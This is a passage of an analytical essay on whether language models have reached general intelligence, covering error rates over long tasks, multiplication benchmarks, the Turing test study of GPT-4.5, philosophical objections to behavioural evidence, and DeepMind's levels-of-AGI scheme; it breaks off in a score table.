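A failure can also be evidence of how a model reaches its answers. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig complain that critics look for gaps in the models' abilities and then claim that the gaps reflect fundamental flaws. Marcus still argues this way, and his published version of the 2026 essay by Quattrociocchi and colleagues opens with "a continuing stream of ridiculous AI fails". Whether a gap reflects a fundamental flaw depends a good deal on the kind of mistake.

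Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, gave models increasingly large multiplication problems until each made its first mistake. The smallest model in the Qwen2.5 family answered 2 when asked for 1 × 1. The next smallest first failed at 1 × 21, answering 42. Sato suspects that these models were relying on a partly memorised table. A much larger model in the family first failed at 34 × 29, answering 1,006 instead of 986. The last digit is right and the answer is off by exactly 20, which looks like a carrying error by a system that does follow the rule. Marcus and Davis would need errors that come from memorising to show that something basic is missing, but a list of wrong answers alone does not distinguish these from slips in applying a rule.

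### Forty facts and forty moves

Small error rates matter a good deal in long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and an error at one step has no effect on the chance of an error at any other. The probability that it completes $n$ steps without an error is then

$$P(\text{no error}) = p^{\,n}$$

A short biography might contain 40 facts. If the model gets each one right 98% of the time, the chance that the whole text has no errors is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. In chess, a player whose moves are legal 99% of the time gets through 40 moves without an illegal one in about 67% of games. If 99.7% of the moves are legal, this rises to about 89%. To get 40 steps right in 95% of attempts, the model would need to be about 99.87% accurate at each step.

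So both sides can use the same measurement. A model that gets 98% of facts right can still make at least one mistake in most of the biographies it writes. Whether it is fairer to count facts or biographies depends on how much a single mistake matters. A biography with a wrong date may still be useful, but an illegal move can't be played.

The same arithmetic underlies a point that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig take from the researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. On a test of five-digit arithmetic, small models get everything wrong and larger ones suddenly get most of it right, as if a new ability had appeared. The improvement is gradual when the test gives partial credit for correct digits and includes some shorter numbers. The product of two five-digit numbers usually has ten digits. If accuracy on each digit rises from 80% to 90% and then to 99%, the share of fully correct products rises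 from 11% to 35% and then to 90%, again assuming independence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conclude that general intelligence is continuous. That may be so, but a product with nine correct digits out of ten is no use to someone who needs the right answer.

Real errors are rarely independent. A model that confuses two people of the same name will get the birthplace, the university and the employer wrong. When errors cluster, more of the texts are free of them at the same average accuracy. In the extreme case, 2% of the biographies are entirely wrong and the other 98% have no errors.

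But some steps are also harder than others, which lowers the share of error-free biographies. If a model always gets 39 of the facts right but finds the correct date of death only one time in five, its average accuracy is still 98%, yet only 20% of its biographies have no errors. That is the lowest share possible at 98% accuracy, because a biography of 40 facts then contains 0.8 errors on average, so at most 80% of biographies can contain any. The share of error-free biographies could therefore be anywhere between 20% and 98%, and the 45% is more a reference point than a prediction.

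Sato mentions evidence that once a language model has written something false, what it writes next often suffers too. This makes a flawed text worse but does not change how many texts are flawless, since it only affects texts that already contain an error. Checking for errors and correcting them changes that number. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that reasoning models do much better at tasks of this kind because they can double-check their work. For a model that corrects itself, $p$ has to be the accuracy after the corrections.

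Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google tested the independence assumption on long addition in *AI-rithmetic* (2026). They gave seven models pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Many mistakes came at what they call close carries, columns whose digits add up to 9 or 10, where the model wrongly carried a one or failed to carry it. For problems with exactly 15 close carries, they recorded how many a model got through before its first mistake. If the chance of a mistake is the same at each close carry and independent of the others, the results should follow a known curve, and they often did, quite closely. Several models did better than the curve predicts at the last close carry.

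The other common mistake, which followed a different pattern, was to shift one of the two numbers by a few places before adding. A single shift can ruin the entire answer. Most of GPT-5's mistakes were of this type. It was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, apparently because its tokens hold three digits each and other lengths leave a shorter token at the end. Human bookkeepers don't have this problem, and it would be hard to predict from the difficulty of the sum.

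### Should a machine be as reliable as a calculator?

The obvious answer to Marcus and Davis is that people make mistakes too. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say so in passing when they include flaws "often exhibited by humans" among those an AGI may have. Few adults can multiply two five-digit numbers in their heads, but nobody concludes from this that most adults lack general intelligence. Legg had similarly said that some people now wanted to set the bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass.

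Marcus replied that machines should be held to a different standard. He agreed that people are bad at arithmetic with long numbers, but he expects a calculator to be right every time, and would not buy one that was merely better than the average person, or even the best person. Likewise, he expects his car to go forward when he presses the accelerator, and he expects a chatbot asked for a biography to summarise what is known without making anything up. He wanted something like the computer in Star Trek, and thought beating "Joe Sixpack" was a poor substitute. He also pointed out that ordinary people could not pass two of his five tests from 2022, so AGI had never been only about outperforming ordinary people.

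It is reasonable to demand a calculator's reliability from products. A firm that buys accounting software doesn't care how well its staff would do the same sums unaided. The demand is harder to accept as a condition for general intelligence. A calculator is right every time partly because it does so little, and a standard that only calculators meet would exclude every human being, although human intelligence is the model for general intelligence. Marcus's own definition is less strict. It requires reliability "comparable to (or beyond)" that of humans, so a machine that matched a careful accountant would satisfy it.

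Marcus makes a better version of the argument in the same post, writing that an AGI should do what people ask, decline what it can't do, and know the difference. This doesn't require perfection. A person asked to multiply two long numbers will usually reach for a pencil or say they can't do it in their head, and someone who gave a wrong answer with complete confidence would seem to lack ordinary judgement. On this version, the problem with the 2023 models is that their wrong products looked just like correct answers.

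### Five-digit multiplication since 2023

Multiplication is a good example for this dispute because it meets every condition in the Noema sentence and children learn long multiplication at school. Using that method on two five-digit numbers means working out 25 products of single digits and adding them up with carries.

Marcus and Davis were right that GPT-4 was very bad at multi-digit multiplication. In a 2023 study by Dziri and colleagues, cited in *How Do Humans Write Code?* (2024), it got 59% of three-digit products right, 4% of four-digit products and none of the five-digit ones. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023), which Bubeck co-wrote, also found that GPT-4 had trouble with large products.

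The formula for repeated steps helps show what kind of failure this was. Three-digit multiplication needs nine products of single digits. If GPT-4 had an equal chance of success at each, its overall accuracy of 59% would imply about 94% per step. At that rate, it would get 39% of four-digit problems right, which need 16 such products, and 23% of five-digit problems. It actually got 4% and 0%. This is a rough calculation, but so steep a fall does not look like the result of following the school method with occasional slips.

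Part of the reason is that a model that answers at once cannot write out intermediate steps. It has to write the leading digits first, although they depend on carries from the right. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes researchers who trained small networks to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. All of the networks stayed below 1% accuracy. A network has to store earlier results to produce the later digits, and these networks did not learn to do that under standard training. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) reports a similar weakness in two small models trained on multiplication. They got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time. The middle digits depend on the most partial products and carries, and in the hardest cases the models got only about 10% of them right.

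Reasoning models can write the partial results down, and this made a large difference. In November 2024 the computer scientist Yuntian Deng said in AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* that GPT-4o had struggled with four-digit numbers and o1 only beyond nine digits. In *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, Zhang and Graf (2025) gave four models ten problems with five-digit numbers, three times each. GPT-4o got 2 of the 30 right and o1 got all 30. When two copies of GPT-4o discussed the problems and checked each other's work, they got 14. But DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3, got 28 right, while its reasoning model, R1, got only 4, apparently because R1 went over its intermediate steps so much that it lost track of the important ones.

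The same contrast can appear within one model. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 97.8% of a set of multiplications right to 15 significant digits at its maximum reasoning setting, and 14.2% at its minimum.

By 2026 the best models could do far more than Marcus and Davis had asked for. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal check, tested dozens of models on seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 up to the product of two nine-digit numbers. In May 2025 none of them solved the last one. When the check was extended in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all seven right in all five attempts. The comparison is not quite fair to the older models, because the answer key for the hardest product had been wrong. It was computed in the programming language JavaScript, which rounded the number, so ordinary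 software is also exact only within limits.

The most recent test is harder. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) compared ten language models on multiplying numbers of 2 to 20 digits and adding numbers of up to 1,000 digits, apparently without tools. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon got every multiplication right. This is strong evidence that the leading models no longer have the failure seen in 2023, but it isn't a guarantee, because each length had only 20 problems. A model with a 5% chance of error on each problem would still have a 36% chance of getting all 20 right.

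The models' remaining mistakes were all on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Few people would attempt such a sum by hand, so these failures are little evidence about competence at ordinary tasks. They are relevant, however, to Marcus's demand that a machine should know what it can't do. GPT-6.1 Sol made three mistakes in 220 problems, and each time it gave a complete answer in the same form as its correct ones, although it had plenty of room left for more working.

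Models that have to answer immediately still fail at much smaller numbers. When Sato asked GPT-5.2 for only the answer, it got every product right up to 126 × 126, nearly 16,000 of them, but then gave 127 × 82 as 10,314, which is 100 too low. High average accuracy can hide such limits. Two Qwen2.5 models each scored 98.6% on products up to 99 × 99, but one made its first mistake at 34 and the other at 43. Small models also remain poor. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five of them on numbers of up to four digits, and the best got 61% right. One of the five, Qwen3.5-2B, was off by only about 1% on average, which is accurate enough for estimates but not for work that needs exact figures, such as invoices.

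A calculator or a few lines of code should prevent these errors, and commercial chatbots now often use such tools for large numbers. Forbidding them would be odd, since people use calculators too and the Noema essay lists using other software among frontier models' abilities. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it did much better than the models without code, but it still made mistakes when it skipped the tool or miscopied the result.

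Marcus wants a guarantee from a calculator, which a high score on a sample of problems can't provide. Mohsenvand gives one for the arithmetic in the Sketchpad system, where a conventional program gives a small language model three cells of a written calculation at a time, and the model returns a digit, a carry and the next operation. The model receives nothing else, so it has only 2,446 possible inputs. Mohsenvand checked all of them and proved that the arithmetic is then exact for numbers of any length, provided the surrounding program is correct. A second proof shows that no finite set of tests can give the same assurance if the model can also read its own earlier steps, as reasoning models do. Sketchpad's guarantee covers only the arithmetic. A conversational version, which has to turn each question into a calculation itself, set up the wrong calculation for about 7% of new word problems.

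## The argument from how we judge other people

In February 2026 four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in Nature that we should judge machines by the standard we apply to one another, whereas Marcus would hold them to the standard of a calculator. We credit a colleague with general intelligence because of what she says and does, without looking inside her head to check that she understands a problem. The researchers argued that the same evidence should be enough for machines, and that current language models supply it.

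### The case in Nature

The argument comes from Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an invited journal comment. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin works on the theory of machine learning, and Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*: "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

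They then ask for enough breadth, meaning ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. They also ask for enough depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They think any exact threshold for either would be arbitrary, so they rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it however good they are at arithmetic.

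In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued from the range of tasks a model can take on. Chen and colleagues argue more from fairness, and much of their comment rejects requirements that they think people wouldn't meet either. Johnson, who wrote the university's account of the comment, reports that they think a general intelligence need not be perfect, because experts make mistakes even in their own subjects. It also need not master everything, work the way a human brain does, or surpass people. Nor does it have to be fast or profitable, which they regard as standards that industry has added.

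They assess the evidence at three levels:

| Level | What counts as evidence | Do current models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not claimed; few people meet it |

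They say hallucination is becoming rarer and would not disqualify the models anyway, because people also have false memories and biases and often state them with confidence. This shows that a general intelligence can sometimes make things up. But the same argument would excuse any rate of error, and they don't say what rate would be too high. Elisa Freschi, one of the philosophers who replied on Daily Nous, objected that models make kinds of mistakes that people don't, and that the word "hallucination" hides this difference. Another commenter there added that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of her answers might be wrong, and expected her doubts to match her actual errors fairly well.

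Chen and colleagues also point out that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than the models have already provided. There is a good reason for this. When a stranger asks sensibly for directions, we already know that nearly all adults can learn a card game, remember yesterday and notice when they are lost, so one sensible sentence is enough to confirm that the stranger is an ordinary case. We have no such background knowledge about a new machine. Melanie Mitchell writes in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that tests designed for people rely on assumptions, such as that the candidate hasn't memorised large portions of the internet. So it isn't a double standard to want more evidence from a machine than from a stranger, though this is no reason to dismiss the evidence a machine does provide.

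### GPT-4.5 in the Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Johnson mentions that in March 2025 interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) is the source of that figure. Its second author is Benjamin Bergen, not the Leon Bergen of the Nature comment.

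The researchers recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, an interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with a person and an AI system side by side, then decided which was human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages each. The researchers tested two models, GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, with and without a "persona" prompt, which told the model to act like a shy 19-year-old who likes video games. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

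| System | Chosen as the human by students | By Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

An interrogator who guessed at random would choose the machine half the time. GPT-4.5 with the persona did significantly better than that in both groups, and real people won only 27% of its 254 games. This test is harder than the earlier ones, in which real people still did better than the model. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that the best version of GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games and people in 66%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), where the interrogator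 talked to only one partner, reported 54% and 67%.

The 73% is much weaker evidence of intelligence than it appears. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge with and without the persona, but it succeeded twice as often with it. The persona prompt included instructions to leave out full stops, keep most replies under five words and not pretend to know much about the world. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which is far less capable by any ordinary measure. Some interrogators took ELIZA for a person because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Most games involved small talk, and interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Jones and Bergen themselves conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence.

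Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismiss the test as one that programs pass by exploiting gullible judges, and cite an older chatbot called Eugene Goostman. That is a bit hasty here, because the judges usually spotted ELIZA, and GPT-4.5 had to seem more human than an actual person in the same game. Jones and Bergen also argue that taking on a persona from a prompt is part of what makes the model flexible. The result supports the claim that GPT-4.5 can hold an adequate conversation, which is all that the lowest level of evidence requires, but it can't support the claim about experts.

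### Similar answers from different processes

Quattrociocchi and colleagues mainly reply that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. They cite pigeons that psychologists trained in the 1960s to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without. The pigeons also succeeded with new photographs, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about anything else. This example is a good objection to a claim based on one skill, but it is weaker against Chen and colleagues, who require ability in many domains to rule out such cases.

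Their evidence about language models is an experiment on judging whether news sources are reliable. They report that models often reached the same verdicts as human evaluators but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, and mentioned the consequences of being wrong. The models tended to give confident verdicts even when the uncertainty was explicit in the material.

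The published study, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), compared six models with expert ratings and human evaluations under the same framework. It says more cautiously that the results "suggest" that models "may rely" on associations between words and on statistical expectations instead of reasoning about the case.

An earlier version, *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), had no human participants. It showed three models the homepages of 2,302 news outlets and compared their answers with ratings by NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites. The models recognised between 85% and 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected a third of those. When models were given only the outlet's web address, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 0.85 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini from 0.79 to 0.77,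 on a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses.

So GPT-4o mini could do nearly as well without reading the page. That is good reason to suspect that it was recalling a reputation, but not proof, since a model that can answer from memory may still read a page when given one. Gemini's score did improve with the page. People also judge newspapers by name, and a longtime news reader could rate many of these outlets from a list of titles. The models tested were also small ones from 2024, while the Nature comment is about the frontier models of early 2026.

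The finding about confidence seems to me the most damaging, if it holds for newer models, but it doesn't show that behaviour is a poor guide. Whether a judge says "I can't tell" is itself behaviour, so a researcher who recorded confidence along with the verdict would see the difference without looking inside the model. The experiment therefore counts against the depth of the models' judgement on the behavioural evidence that Chen and colleagues recommend using.

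The Yale Review has a clearer example of why the process matters. A 2018 paper reported on a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions as harmless or malignant with high accuracy. But the network was more likely to label a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Rulers were common in photographs of malignant lesions, so relying on them improved its accuracy on the test. A doctor who used the network on photographs without rulers might get much worse results, and she couldn't have predicted this from its test score.

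### The look-up table

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, offered the most basic objection on Daily Nous. He imagines an enormous table that lists every possible conversation up to some length, each with a suitable next reply. A machine that only looks up the conversation so far and prints the reply could pass any test done by keyboard. Maudlin says no one would call the machine intelligent, only the people who filled in the table, so behaving intelligently is not the same as being intelligent.

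Such a table could never exist. Even with only ten sensible choices for each token, a conversation of 100 tokens could go in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts that the table would be too large but thinks its size is irrelevant because his argument is about concepts. His objection is correct against a definition of intelligence as nothing but the right outputs.

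It matters a lot, however, if behaviour is only evidence of intelligence. A language model has far too few numbers to store a reply to every conversation, so when it answers a new question well, it must be working the answer out in some way that needs less storage. That method could still be shallow, as with the rulers, but it isn't a table. Maudlin also says language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs need not be larger than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

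His other point is harder to answer. In a grocery store we can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If we learned that many people had spent years making imitation fruit, and that the store might stock it, a glance would no longer be enough. He argues that we should likewise take into account that a large team of engineers built the language model and that it did not grow up or go to school. He calls this ordinary reasoning from all the available evidence, not bias.

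Probability theory bears him out. Let $I$ be the hypothesis that a system has general intelligence and $B$ the behaviour we have observed. Then

$$\frac{P(I \mid B)}{P(\text{not } I \mid B)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not } I)} \times \frac{P(B \mid I)}{P(B \mid \text{not } I)}$$

The left side is the odds of intelligence after we see the behaviour. The first fraction on the right is the odds before, and the second is the probability of the behaviour with intelligence divided by its probability without. Suppose a candidate with general intelligence passes a law exam 90% of the time. A person without it who can't look up the answers might pass 1% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds by 90. A machine without it might pass 30% of the time because it has absorbed thousands of old exams, so a pass multiplies the odds by only 3. If we start from even odds, we end up 99% sure about the person and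 75% sure about the machine. I have invented these numbers, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend on the exact values.

The formula also limits what Maudlin can conclude. If the exam uses problems unlike any in the training data, the 30% should fall, and the machine's pass becomes better evidence. Yet when another commenter asked whether any performance could convince him by itself, Maudlin answered "of course not". The look-up table supports that answer only if we take the possibility of such a table seriously, and we have no reason to.

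Alfredo Vannacci would not accept performance alone as evidence of intelligence either. *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature (Vannacci, 2026), argues that only people are black boxes. On this view, we attribute intelligence to people because nobody fully understands how a brain produces intelligent behaviour, and we have no other explanation. Language models were built by engineers, and the principle they work on, the statistical prediction of tokens, already explains what they do. *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version published in Italian, adds that a system can be too complex to trace step by step without being mysterious.

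But "it predicts tokens" explains rather little, because it would be equally true of a model that multiplies correctly and of one that has memorised a few products, although the two behave quite differently on new numbers. In Johnson's account, Leon Bergen says researchers do not understand why these systems turned out so capable. Vannacci's standard would also count against people if neuroscientists one day found a sufficient explanation of all human behaviour in terms of cells and signals, though people would presumably still be intelligent.

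### Behaving as if one knows

A language model can pass the bar exam, but Salvaggio (2026) would say only that it behaves as if it knows the law. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, he accuses the industry of circular reasoning. Philosophers listed the outward signs of thought, companies built machines to produce those signs, and now the signs are supposed to show that the machines think.

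The charge of circularity is fair for the Turing test, where the researchers told GPT-4.5 to convince people that it was human. It is weaker for mathematics and programming, because a model can't get a proof or a program right just by sounding clever. Schools also teach a skill and then test it on new problems, and we don't usually call that circular.

Salvaggio concedes that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can, because code either runs or it doesn't. His best examples of a difference come from outside programming. A lonely user may feel consoled by a chatbot, but it can't offer the presence of another person, and a model has no experience of a police baton to draw on when studying police brutality. Those are real limits, though the second also applies to a brilliant lawyer who has no such experience. On law itself, he complains that models don't behave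 as if they value truth, which is a claim about behaviour that could be tested.

The philosopher Edward Feser goes further in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026). He argues that we know stage magicians produce only the appearance of magic, however good the trick, because they use sleight of hand. In his view, we likewise know that computers produce only the appearance of intelligence, because they respond to the physical shape of symbols and not to their meaning. The analogy doesn't fit addition, since people can use a computer's correct sum, whereas a magician doesn't really saw anyone in half. But Feser takes intelligence to include a grasp of concepts, which he thinks correct answers alone can't establish. He also objects that defining intelligence by "cognitive" tasks is circular if cognitive tasks are just those that require intelligence. The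 clear cases that Chen and colleagues rely on reduce this problem but don't remove it, since their critics disagree about which cases are clear.

### Bodies and the changing definition

Chen and colleagues say that requiring a body shows an anthropocentric bias. They argue that we would consider an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and note that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and a synthetic voice. Daniel Story, on Daily Nous, found this "shifty". Chen and colleagues had defined general intelligence by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, and some of those involve moving and handling things, so they can't fairly object when a critic applies that standard. By their definition, the alien might be intelligent without having general intelligence.

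They could answer that moving a hand isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions. But a carpenter who feels that a joint is about to give, or a parent who gets a struggling toddler into a coat, is surely using some kind of intelligence. If the definition excludes all such tasks, it covers only the intelligence needed for desk work. I think it is perfectly reasonable to claim that a machine has that, but it is a smaller claim than the one in the title.

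Hawking is a poor example in any case. Will Conner pointed out in the same discussion that Hawking was an embodied person who set his own goals, and that some researchers think general intelligence depends on adapting to feedback from one's surroundings. Hawking also had the use of his body for his first two decades. His case shows that a person can keep general intelligence after losing most movement, but not that anything could acquire it without a body.

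Conner was equally dissatisfied with their treatment of goals. They concede that models generally act only when a user starts them, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered questions accurately but only when asked. The comparison only restates their position, because the critics dispute whether a system like that counts as generally intelligent.

### Does the mechanism matter once we know the behaviour?

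Suppose two machines would respond identically in every situation anyone could put them in, but one reasons its way to its answers and the other looks them up in Maudlin's table. Maudlin and Feser would say that only the first could be intelligent. No experiment could show that they are wrong, because the machines never behave differently. Chen and colleagues might agree about the table, since they describe intelligence as a functional property that different materials can realise, and how a system gets from question to answer could be part of its function.

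We never see all of a real model's behaviour, so knowing the mechanism behind its answers helps everyone predict the ones we haven't seen. Once researchers knew that the skin network relied on the ruler, they could tell where it would fail. Similarly, some researchers look inside networks trained on board games for a record of where the pieces stand. Finding one would make it more likely that the network can handle new positions, and neither side has any reason to ignore that evidence. The practical disagreement is therefore about how far to trust a sample of good behaviour, and better tests can narrow it. No test could settle the disagreement about real and simulated intelligence, which has no bearing on whether a model will do a given job.

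### One person, the average or the best

The other disagreement is about which humans "human-level" refers to. In Johnson's account, Chen says that no individual can solve every problem, and he compares models with individuals: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." His critics often use a different comparison. One commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on another philosophy blog, Leiter Reports, thought it reasonable to set the bar at the peak of human intelligence.

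The choice can decide the answer. Imagine, again with invented scores, a world with two people and three tasks:

| | Law | Chemistry | Planning a family holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 90 | 20 | 90 |
| Chemist | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Average of the two | 55 | 55 | 90 |
| Better of the two | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Model | 75 | 75 | 60 |

The model beats the average person at two of the three tasks but loses to the better person at all three. It beats each individual at only one task, yet its mean score is 70, while the lawyer and the chemist each average 67. If we count the holiday task twice, the model's mean falls to 67.5 and theirs rises to 72.5.

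Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that this problem has no principled solution, because tasks can be divided up and weighted in many ways, and for any formula there is another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. They call the human level a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, so neither odd mistakes alone nor a good result on one kind of test settles whether an AI has general intelligence. *Turing cycles*, a short blog post on the comment, concludes that the answer to the title question is yes in one sense and no in another.

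Even so, some comparisons are fairer than others. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika were right to reject expertise in every field as the standard. A population average is not much better, since it combines one person's knowledge of law with another's knowledge of chemistry and describes nobody. The remaining option is to compare a model with an individual, as Chen and colleagues did, but that comparison should cover everything the individual can do. A lawyer and a chemist have very different skills, yet both can plan a holiday. A model that lacks abilities practically every adult has differs from all of them, and knowing more chemistry doesn't obviously make up for that.

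Another commenter on Leiter Reports wanted to compare the model with a person who had the same memory, data and energy. He thought that declaring the two equal without doing so was like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we had achieved flight. Matching those resources would be a good way to compare how efficiently people and machines learn. It is less convincing as a test of what a machine can do now, since we don't judge a lawyer less capable for having had a better library.

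Chen and colleagues argue similarly about learning, saying that a chess master who needed ten years to become one plays as well as one who needed a single year. That is true of chess, but if both had to take up an unfamiliar game next week, most people would bet on the faster learner. General intelligence includes dealing with things one has not yet learned, so slow learning is a defect in the ability itself and not just in how it was acquired. Freschi objected to the comparison on much the same grounds, noting that an infant learns a language from a tiny fraction of the text that a model needs.

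A real example from law shows that it matters which person we compare a model with. Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law who runs the blog, reports that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He explains that judges sometimes decide for reasons of policy or politics that they leave out of their written opinions, so those reasons are missing from the opinions a model is trained on. The model therefore falls short of a judge but not of a student. One reader replied that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence, and we would normally say the same of the student. But we expect a student who goes to work for a judge to learn the unwritten reasons within a year or so.

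## Definitions by degree, and what company declarations rest on

Some researchers think AGI is a matter of degree, like knowledge of the law. A law student, a law clerk and a judge all know some law, and it would be odd to ask which of them "has" it. These researchers would rather describe how well a system performs, and at which tasks, than say whether it is AGI. But executives keep promising or announcing AGI, and a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft once depended on whether it had been reached.

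### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, published the best-known scheme of this kind in November 2023. They compared nine definitions of AGI or something close to it, from the Turing test to the Noema essay published a few weeks earlier. All nine required some breadth, but some set no standard of performance. The scheme rates systems on both breadth and performance.

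Breadth has only two categories. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance has six levels:

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | A calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small jobs online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
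| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

Suppose 100 people take a writing test, and only people fluent in written English are included. A Competent system does at least as well as 50 of them, an Expert system at least as well as 90, and an Exceptional one at least as well as 99.

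This makes the second level much harder than the first. A system only has to match someone who knows no Welsh to be Emerging at translating it, but has to match the median person who can translate Welsh to be Competent. A Competent AGI must reach that second level at most cognitive tasks, so it has to match the median translator at translation and the median programmer at programming. No individual can do that, so the standard is stricter than Chen and colleagues' comparison with one person.

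Both sides could find support in the table. It labels ChatGPT "Emerging AGI", and Morris and colleagues place the Noema definition at the same level. But they think Competent AGI, which no public system had reached, best fits many of the older definitions. They match the even stricter definition in OpenAI's charter with Exceptional AGI.

Percentiles also hide the kind of mistake that Marcus and Davis care about. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because it draws better than most people, although it sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. By their own rule, they should have compared it with people who can draw, and hardly any illustrator makes that mistake.

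The scheme can't yet classify a new model because nobody has agreed on the tasks. Morris and colleagues deliberately offer no benchmark. They require the stated performance on "most" tasks, but later say that the share will be very high, though probably not 100%. They also say that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. A model that matches the median skilled adult on 70 out of 100 tasks would be a Competent AGI if "most" means a majority, but probably not if the share must be very high. Under the last test, the answer depends on whether ordinary people can do the other 30.

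They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Once a system had passed most of the tasks, including the new ones, any undiscovered failures would be too specialised to matter in practice. This is a reasonable answer to critics who can always think of one more test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Google researchers, describes the levels as a first step but says that a lack of empirical grounding makes progress hard to communicate. It proposes starting from a list of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match.

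### A score out of 100

A group of 33 researchers, including Gary Marcus and the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, had already drawn up such a list and attached scores to it. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult".

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. For over a century, psychologists have given many different tests to large numbers of people and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group suggests an underlying ability, such as working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten of these abilities, adapt the tests for machines, and make each ability worth up to 10 points. They count a total of 100 as AGI.

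| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
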